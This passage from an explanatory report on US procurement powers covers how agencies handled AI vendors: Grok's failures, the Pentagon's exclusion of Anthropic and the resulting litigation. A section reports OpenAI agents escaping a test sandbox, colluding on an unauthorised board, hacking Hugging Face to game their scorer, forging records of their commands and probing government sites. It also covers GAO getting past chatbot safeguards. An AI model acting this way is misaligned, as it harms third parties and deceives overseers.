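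If the agency head determines that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency can exclude the vendor first and hear its objections later. Congress did not define "urgent". The agency must carry out the exclusion within 60 days of the determination and tell Congress within seven days of doing so. It must also notify the vendor as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency, consider any reply promptly, and change the determination if the reply warrants it. A vendor may therefore lose its contracts before it has seen the case against it, and its reply will go to officials who have already decided to exclude it.

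Both statutes require officials to rule out less intrusive measures, which could protect domestic vendors more than foreign ones. An American company can accept a new contract term that an American court will enforce, or fix a fault under the agency's supervision, whereas no promise from Kaspersky could bind the Russian security services. But neither statute specifies how thoroughly officials must look for alternatives, so the protection depends on how closely a court reviews their conclusion.

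The two statutes also differ in where a vendor can sue. Under FASCSA, a vendor can seek review only by petitioning the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Cir. 2026). Section 3252 names no special court, so a vendor can sue in an ordinary federal trial court, provided the secretary has not invoked secrecy. The Pentagon used both statutes against Anthropic, so the company had to bring two cases on opposite sides of the country.

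The Constitution may require more process than either statute does. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California presumed that Congress left the usual contractor protections out of Section 3252 because most of the hostile actors it had in mind were foreigners without due process rights. But foreign companies sometimes have those rights. The same court cited a D.C. Circuit ruling on Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". In that case, the D.C. Circuit applied the rule that officials who give no advance notice must show why earlier notice would have harmed national security.

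### How far an order reaches into contractors' systems

Both are procurement powers that govern who may supply the government. An agency can reject a source that fails its supply chain standards, refuse to let a contractor hire that source, or tell the contractor to leave it out. Neither power includes deleting copies the agency already has, which an agency would normally do through its ordinary control over its own computers and contracts.

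Section 3252 is the narrower of the two. It covers only national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, for commanding forces and inside weapons, and technology that the Pentagon buys to put into them. The department's regulations leave out equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally. A defence contractor might therefore have to keep an excluded product out of a missile but could still use it in its accounts department.

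Government lawyers accepted an even narrower reading in the Anthropic litigation. They told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They also said that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor with a general licence from using Claude to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could still forbid that, but only under another authority.

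FASCSA also covers ordinary office technology, and lets an agency find that a vendor is not a "responsible" source, the basic standard for winning federal work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors with the standard FASCSA clauses may have to find out where they use Anthropic products in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. The firm expects disputes over whether these duties extend to administrative functions that support a company's business generally. The contractor rule in Section 889, the Huawei statute, is broader and clearly covers such functions.

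### The Commerce Department's rules for foreign adversaries

The Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from the US market in 2024 under powers that began with a 2019 executive order. The order lets the department block technology transactions, or attach conditions to them, if the technology comes from a person or company that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or can direct, or that is subject to its jurisdiction. The department's main rules, issued in 2021, named six foreign adversaries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The department makes an initial determination, gives the parties a chance to respond or offer safeguards, and then decides.

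The rules can cover a company incorporated in the United States. They covered Kaspersky's American subsidiary because its Russian parent controlled it, and the department can also block an American firm from reselling an adversary's software. But they don't cover a company with American owners, management and technology, however dangerous its product may be. This is the one place where the law itself distinguishes domestic vendors from foreign ones. The department could not use the rules to take a misaligned model off the market if the model were entirely American, or if it came from France or Japan.

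### Suspension and debarment

When an agency no longer trusts an American contractor, it usually turns to suspension or debarment under the Federal Acquisition Regulation. An official decides whether the company is "presently responsible", meaning honest and reliable enough to do business with now. A conviction or civil judgment for fraud, bribery or a similar offence can be enough for debarment. Without one, the official can still debar the company if a preponderance of the evidence shows, for example, that it wilfully failed to perform a contract or has a history of poor performance. The official can also debar it for any other cause serious enough to cast doubt on its responsibility.

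The agency sends the company a notice of proposed debarment with its reasons. This notice alone bars the company from new contracts while the case is pending. The company has 30 days to respond, in writing or in person. If there was no conviction and important facts are in genuine dispute, it can have a hearing with witnesses. Suspension is faster because it requires only "adequate evidence" and an immediate need to protect the government, and the company can object afterwards. A suspension generally has to end within 12 months, or 18 if prosecutors ask for an extension, unless legal proceedings have begun.

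Debarment normally binds the whole executive branch, so it is broader than a supply chain exclusion by one agency. It also extends to subcontracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited a rule that bars contractors from awarding debarred firms most subcontracts worth more than $45,000. The rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, which might well include an off-the-shelf chatbot. Agencies can also usually let a debarred firm's existing contracts continue.

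Many cases end in a settlement called an administrative agreement. The company replaces managers, tightens its controls and often pays for an outside monitor. In return, the agency lets it bid again. The regulation permits debarment only to protect the government, not to punish, so a company that has convincingly reformed has a good argument for reinstatement, while Kaspersky had no comparable way to regain eligibility.

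WorldCom is an example of how this works for a large supplier. The company, which also traded as MCI, was one of the government's main telecoms suppliers when it admitted in June 2002 to an accounting fraud that eventually came to about $11 billion. GSA proposed debarment on 31 July 2003, more than a year later. Agencies kept their existing service, and GSA lifted the bar in January 2004, after about five months. The phone lines had worked throughout, and GSA had objected to the company's ethics and internal controls.

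BP's suspension lasted longer, at nearly 16 months. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended the company in November 2012, shortly after it agreed to plead guilty to crimes connected with the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which had killed eleven workers. The agency ended the suspension in March 2014 under a five-year agreement with independent oversight. BP is based in London, so it is not strictly a domestic vendor, but the agency treated it and its American subsidiaries much as it would have treated an American company.

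These cases involved misconduct, and the procedure is less suited to a faulty AI model. An agency could point to repeated failures under a contract, but it would normally demand a repair or end the contract long before it declared the whole company irresponsible. Debarment would make more sense if the developer had lied about test results.

### Few uses before 2026

The government rarely announced using its supply chain powers. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, described Section 4713 as "rarely used" when the D.C. Circuit heard Anthropic's case in May 2026. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, called Anthropic's designation under Section 3252 "unprecedented". Since the secretary can keep the basis for an exclusion secret, the government may have used these powers earlier without outsiders knowing.

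The first public FASCSA order came almost seven years after the act and targeted Acronis, a cybersecurity company based in Switzerland rather than in the United States or an adversary country. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the order in September 2025, but it had been in effect since 11 July and has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). It covers contracts involving the intelligence agencies and systems that hold sensitive compartmented information, a tightly restricted kind of classified material. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that the order stops new purchases and requires the removal of Acronis products from those systems.

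FASCSA also created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that recommends exclusions and removals. The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence can turn those recommendations into orders for the systems they oversee. The Acronis order relied on this power, which Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) traces to a different section of Title 41 from Section 4713. Unlike Section 4713, that section expressly covers removing products already in use.

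The intelligence office published the order on SAM.gov, the government's contractor website, which contractors must check for new orders at least every three months. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), once contractors sign a new contract or modify an old one to include the restriction, they may not supply Acronis products to the agencies the order covers or to other agencies that adopt it.

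The published order gives no reason for excluding Acronis, according to LexBlog, so it is a poor guide to how much evidence officials need or how they would treat an American company. It does show that officials will use FASCSA against a vendor from a non-adversary country.

### What the texts leave to judges

As written, American law allows the government to exclude American companies, so a lack of legal authority does not explain why it rarely does. Debarment was designed largely for American companies, and FASCSA applies to "any person". Only the Commerce rules require a foreign connection. An agency that keeps a domestic AI model after a safety failure has therefore usually chosen to do so, though it may have had good reason to doubt that the failure met a statutory definition.

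Judges still have to decide how broadly those definitions apply. It is unclear from the text whether a vendor "manipulates" its product by openly building limits into it, or only by concealed interference. Both statutes use "so as to" to link the act to its effect, and the phrase could refer to the actor's intent or only to the result. Judges must also decide how much evidence officials need to say that someone "may" do harm, and how far to defer to them on national security.

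The two courts that considered Anthropic's exclusion in 2026 reached opposite results, partly because they were applying different statutes. The disagreement is also about how to interpret a statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress's statements show it had different threats in mind.

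## Domestic AI suppliers that stayed after safety failures

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into the Microsoft cloud mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They forged the tokens that show a user has logged in, using a signing key that Microsoft had meant to retire in 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. The company still did not know how the hackers had got the key. The Board, a federal panel without enforcement powers according to CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach*, wanted Microsoft's leaders to publish a plan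 for security reforms with deadlines and to consider holding back new features until they had made substantial progress. *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), a member's account of the review, praised the company's efforts and pointed to its reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Agencies kept using Microsoft's email service after this breach, whereas in June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from the American market because of what Russia might do through its software.

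### Grok: early warnings and wider use

Some officials distrusted Grok well before its public failures. In November 2024 the NSA concluded in a classified review of large language models that Grok had security problems that others, including Claude, did not. The Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok during the Biden administration. Officials there worried that the model's training data was hard to trace, that its guardrails were weak, and that xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking its own product to find flaws). These accounts come from unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). Outsiders cannot read the NSA review, so it is hard to judge how serious the problems were.

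Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, in which the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", did not deter the Pentagon from working with xAI. Days later, xAI announced an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, according to CBS News' *Pentagon to start using Grok as part of a $200 million contract*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic won the same kind of contract.

GSA was more hesitant, though its leaders had been keen. In Technology Magazine's *Revealed*, which retells reporting by Wired, an employee recalls staff asking their superiors whether they were sure and being told "we gotta have Grok". GSA dropped a planned agreement with xAI after the posts, and two of Wired's sources believed the posts were the reason, FedScoop reported. xAI apologised and blamed a software update. A GSA spokesperson then told FedScoop that a model's absence from the agency's offerings should not be read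 as exclusion or a final decision.

That turned out to be accurate. GSA (2025) announced the 42-cent agreement on 25 September 2025. It runs for 18 months, the longest term GSA had given any AI supplier under its OneGov purchasing programme up to then. According to Datamation, a GSA official said the agency had tried to find the root cause of Grok's safety problems and was testing the models continuously. The posts seem to have delayed xAI's agreement by about two months.

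In December the Pentagon agreed to add Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military and civilian staff (Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*). The image scandal broke within weeks. Researchers estimated that Grok had produced more than three million sexual images, including more than 23,000 of children. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, later quoted these figures in a letter to the Pentagon. State attorneys general and regulators abroad, including in the European Union, India and Malaysia, opened investigations, according to Notice & Comment. Musk said xAI would limit the image tools to paying customers.

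By February 2026 GSA staff had written their own report on Grok, concluding that its failures went beyond unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without extra controls the model was too willing to do as users asked. People who had tested Grok for the government also told the Journal that bad data could corrupt it more easily than other models. GSA's head, Ed Forst, issued a warning that reached the White House, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, eventually called a senior xAI executive, according to The New Republic. At the Pentagon, the responsible AI team sent memos up the chain of command questioning whether Grok met government ethics standards. The team's chief, Matthew Johnson, resigned that month, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter told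 the Journal.

Senior officials had warnings from inside three agencies. GSA kept Grok off its testing platform, but its officials were told to put xAI's logo on the site anyway. Josh Gruenbaum of GSA said the agency had followed its procedures and was determined to keep Grok "on schedule". The Pentagon reached a deal to use Grok on classified systems after xAI agreed to allow its use in all lawful scenarios, a condition Anthropic had refused. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called xAI a "national champion".

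Warren asked the Pentagon what testing it had done and whether it had made xAI address the concerns GSA and the NSA had raised. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had already written to the White House budget office for the third time, asking it to bar Grok across the government (Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*). The Pentagon still opened Grok to GenAI.mil users on 31 August 2026 and cleared it for sensitive but unclassified information (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

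The Pentagon may have had defensible reasons for going ahead. GSA's harshest criticism concerned Grok without added controls, and the government version may have controls that the public chatbot lacked. Officials had also found Grok good at playing the enemy in war games. But the department has not published test results that would let outsiders check whether the version on GenAI.mil is safer.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

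In most of Grok's failures, the model produced harmful text or images. The incidents of 2026 involved agents, which are models that can run commands, browse the web and work through a task without a person approving each step.

In July, during cybersecurity tests, some of OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. With OpenAI's permission, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days examining the incident. METR published their assessment on 26 August.

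They found that more than 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports METR's view that the agents were looking for ways to fool the system that scored their work, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had made it look as though they had run different commands from the ones they ran. METR called this forgery small-scale.

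The episode is a much clearer case of misalignment than anything Grok did. OpenAI had not asked for the break-in, and no outside attacker was directing the agents. As in the help-desk example, the agents were trying to get a better score, but these agents could also hack other companies.

Government access to OpenAI's products grew in the following weeks. On 4 August the GPT-5.6 models became available for federal work through a version of ChatGPT approved under FedRAMP, the government's vetting programme for cloud services. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) noted that one of the company's advanced models had helped carry out the attack only weeks earlier. ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil on the same day as Grok, five days after METR published its findings. However, an internal OpenAI model had been involved in 95% of the attack activity, according to Senator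 Josh Hawley, who is investigating the incident. Officials could reasonably regard that model as a different product from the one they were buying.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and Census Bureau data in ways it had not expected. The agents collected public information from the SEC and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for accessing government data but gathered only public information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

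Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had made a rudimentary, unsuccessful attempt to hack the website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. OpenAI had not confirmed this. Transluce also found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and several state governments, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). OpenAI replied that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research on public pages.

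The risk should not have surprised agencies, because former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might accidentally intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have reported break-ins by their agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

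### What the government did instead of dropping a model

As far as press coverage shows, by late November 2026 no US agency had suspended or dropped an American model because of the agent incidents, or issued an order excluding Grok for its failures. Some agencies reportedly moved away from Grok, and other quiet withdrawals could have gone unreported, especially on classified systems. The Pentagon did stop using Claude that autumn, but because of its dispute with Anthropic over usage limits.

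After OpenAI's agents visited their sites, the SEC said publicly that the agents had reached no non-public information, and the Department of Education said it had found no effect on its website or databases. In those statements, neither agency discussed whether the government should keep buying from OpenAI.

Members of Congress responded to OpenAI's conduct, but none of their steps would by itself remove a model from an agency. Hawley, a Republican who chairs a homeland security subcommittee, sent the company 16 questions on 9 September and demanded answers by 1 October. He accused it of letting its tests continue after it knew agents were misbehaving, though METR had not established when OpenAI found out. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity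 agencies the information they needed to assess its models. His request suggests the agencies lacked that information, even though the government had been a customer for more than a year. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The inquiry may not be a response to the break-ins, since it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, 2026).

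On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force. Anthropic signed it four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's exclusion from Pentagon systems. Trump had already said after the website incidents that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

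OpenAI itself took the most drastic step. Hours after disclosing the website incidents, it paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. A training pause delays models that agencies might buy later but does not affect the ones they already use.

### How much of the government now uses these models

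Under agreements with GSA, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models for $1 per agency per year, and Microsoft, Meta and Google made deals for less than a dollar. At those prices, an agency saves almost nothing by leaving a supplier and can hardly pressure one by threatening to stop paying.

The number of users is a better guide to what an agency would lose. GenAI.mil had about 80,000 users when it launched in December 2025 and 1.5 million six months later, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. The Department of War says the total had passed 1.7 million, out of more than 3 million personnel, by the end of August. That total includes anyone who has used the platform at least once, so probably far fewer people rely on it. Even so, its scale is much larger than that of Kaspersky's tiny federal business in 2017.

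Much of the work is mundane. The Pentagon suggested using ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and an OpenAI source gave travel forms as an example. Staff have also started to build agents. A Pentagon team and soldiers at Fort Campbell developed one that cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Such an agent has more access than a chatbot that drafts letters, so a misaligned model could do more damage through it.

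The Pentagon says it wants several suppliers on GenAI.mil so that it does not depend on any one of them. That should make a failed model easier to drop, because staff who lost Grok would still have Gemini and ChatGPT.

### Whether disclosure and repair set these cases apart from Kaspersky

A defender of the agencies could call the comparison with Kaspersky unfair because the American companies admitted their faults and fixed them. This argument has some merit, since OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack, let outside researchers examine it and warned the agencies whose websites its agents had used. Microsoft also cooperated fully with the Cyber Safety Review Board.

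But the companies were not fully open. The State Department, not Microsoft, first noticed the email intrusion, and Microsoft left an inaccurate account of its cause online for months after admitting the error to the Board. Transluce, not OpenAI, publicly disclosed the attempted hack at the Department of Education. Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

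Disclosure also cannot explain why the government treated Kaspersky differently, because DHS objected to Russia's power over the company and had not accused it of hiding a fault. Kaspersky could not remove that power by being more open.

Repair is the better half of the argument, but how far it goes depends on the fault. In some cases a vendor can show its customer that the original problem has gone, and in others it can show only that it has made a repeat less likely:

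| Failure | What the vendor can show | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email, 2023 | The stolen key no longer works | How the hackers got it, and whether they could get another |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | The faulty update is gone | What Grok would write after a different change |
| Grok's sexual images, January 2026 | Only paying customers have the tools | What the tools will make for a customer who pays |
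| Chatbots' attack plans, spring 2026 | Newer models refuse more of the same requests | How they respond to requests that nobody has tested |
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | The test environment is better sealed | Whether the agents would still try to get out |

The attack plans that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) obtained from four chatbots are an intermediate case. GAO's investigators got past the safeguards on each platform in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). All four companies said they had since improved their protections. OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI ran the test itself and GAO did not verify it, according to IBTimes UK's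 *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). An agency also cannot tell from better results on old requests how the model will handle new ways around its safeguards.

Even that kind of test is less convincing for misalignment. OpenAI can close the route its agents took to the internet, and an outside expert can confirm the fix, but neither can confirm that the agents have lost the tendency that made them look for one. A model that behaves well in the next test may have improved, or it may have learned what the testers are checking. The forged commands make this worse because investigators normally rely on records of what a system did, and some of these agents had tampered with theirs.

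Federal officials tend to think of repair as patching. After the Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, told vendors that are slow to patch to stay out of government, according to a July headline in Nextgov/FCW. That rule makes sense for known software flaws, but a developer cannot patch an undetected aim in an AI model.

Like Kaspersky, the developer of a possibly misaligned model cannot prove that its product will not harm the customer later. The likelihood of harm may still be very different. Officials had good evidence that Russia wanted to break into American systems, but they have little idea how often a misaligned model would cause harm when used by an agency. The known break-ins by AI models happened while developers were training or testing them, often with tools and freedom that an office chatbot does not have.

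An agency could reduce its uncertainty by testing the models itself, but the Pentagon has few people for this. In February 2026 its responsible AI unit had filled three of its ten authorised posts. By April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 actions in its plan for responsible AI, according to UA.News' *GAO*, which relays a Defense News report on another GAO audit. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to deal with the shortage, but the unit's parent office did not expect to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Until the posts are filled, the department will depend heavily on its suppliers' accounts of their own repairs.

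## The exclusion of Anthropic, an American vendor

While the Pentagon was bringing Grok into its systems, it was removing Claude. In July 2025 it had given Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, of the same kind it gave xAI. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic was the first developer of leading AI models to deploy them on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk in Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

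### From contract talks to an ultimatum

Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, came with a usage policy listing what the customer agreed not to do with it. The policy for the Pentagon was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

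In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. From early December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later reviewed the emails and found them consistently respectful.

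Amodei's objections were partly technical. He told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that in surveillance it might gather more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. The company also said that giving up the two limits would contradict its values and undermine the purpose of its founding. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

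On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. By then the argument was becoming public. Amodei published an essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

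Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account of the meeting the government has not disputed, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not describe Claude as unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the military, to get Claude without the restrictions. Two days after the meeting, Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

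### The orders and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of trying to seize "veto power" over military decisions and directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk. He also wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would stop a caterer at an army base from using Claude to do its accounts. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose the ban.

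Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its platform for federal employees, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury and others followed in the next week, and the agency responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

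The written reasons came after Hegseth's post. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated Monday 2 March, one working day later. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic under both Section 3252 and FASCSA. In the FASCSA determination he found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", that removing it was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, according to National Law Review. He also invoked the law's procedure for urgent cases, so Anthropic could object only afterwards. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and extended the ban to defence contracts.

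In the 2 March memo, Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. On the morning of 4 March, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The two sides did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

### What the Pentagon feared

Michael mainly worried that Anthropic might interfere with Claude in the middle of a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He wrote that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In his account, the danger had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, demanded an approval role in operational decisions, and become hostile in the press. He also said that during active operations its leadership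 had questioned a use of Claude that its existing contract clearly allowed.

He later said in court declarations that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon, at a meeting on 4 December, to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the red lines. Military planners would understandably object to this, because an officer under missile attack cannot wait while a company in San Francisco considers an exception. He also said that the complaint about questioning an operation referred to a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to one of the department's software vendors.

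The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he says it cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war.

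The government's technical claims changed during the litigation. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updated versions. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that the department feared Anthropic might secretly train its "moral and policy judgments" into a new version before delivering it, and that access to a deployed model was not the true concern.

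Lin counted the change of argument against the government, but the later argument is stronger. It does not depend on Anthropic having access to military computers, and officials inspecting the model's weights would struggle to find a refusal that had been trained into it.

### What Anthropic answered

Anthropic responded to the original fear by saying that it could not do what Michael described. Once it hands a model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see what users type, alter the model or switch it off. The model also does not change by itself. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the feature cannot block anything. The government produced no evidence to the contrary. The two disputed limits were therefore contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it might never have found out if the Pentagon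 had broken them.

Anthropic's answer about future versions of Claude depended on testing. Anthropic cannot update Claude as it would ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test before approving it for use. The testers give the model tasks that resemble real ones, and the Pentagon decides when to deploy it. This testing should catch a model that refuses routine requests. It is less likely to catch one that refuses only in a rare situation the testers didn't try, although the government offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate.

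Anthropic argued that, legally, a supplier that openly states its terms is not a saboteur. It had told the Pentagon in writing which uses it excluded, and had offered to leave. In the D.C. Circuit it called itself "an American company committed to U.S. national security", and said Congress had written FASCSA to guard against hostile states and other bad actors. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the exclusion that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the military operation.

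### Judge Lin's ruling on Section 3252

Lin blocked the orders provisionally on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. She did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Both sides accepted that it could choose its own AI supplier, and the case concerned everything the government had done beyond making that choice.

Lin called the government's record "slim". Its only analysis was Michael's memo, which he had written after the two social media posts it was supposed to justify. By August the government had backed away from the memo's main claim, about access to deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The government still argued that Anthropic's hostility in the press and its criticism of the Pentagon's views on AI had made it impossible to trust the company with the integrity of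 its models. Lin replied that many technology vendors could slip an unwanted function into an update. In her view, Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained why it was refusing the Pentagon's terms.

Section 3252 requires the danger to come from "an adversary". Lin held that an American supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks, and found no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would commit one. She wrote that the limits Congress put on the Secretary's power would mean nothing if he could use the label on any supplier he considered arrogant or hard to trust.

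The Pentagon had also missed steps that the law requires. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record does not show that anyone considered one, and his letters to Congress did not discuss alternatives. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. He said that a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI risk assessments, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

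Lin's most serious finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric in their posts, and Michael's memo cited its public statements as a reason to distrust it. The government said it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in place for two years, during which officials had praised Claude and given Anthropic high-level clearances. She also thought that officials who really feared sabotage would not have threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying them, or told the company a day after designating it that a deal was close.

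Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin set aside the designation and granted a permanent injunction. But she rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on another claim she ruled for five agencies that had taken only interim steps against Anthropic.

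### The D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA

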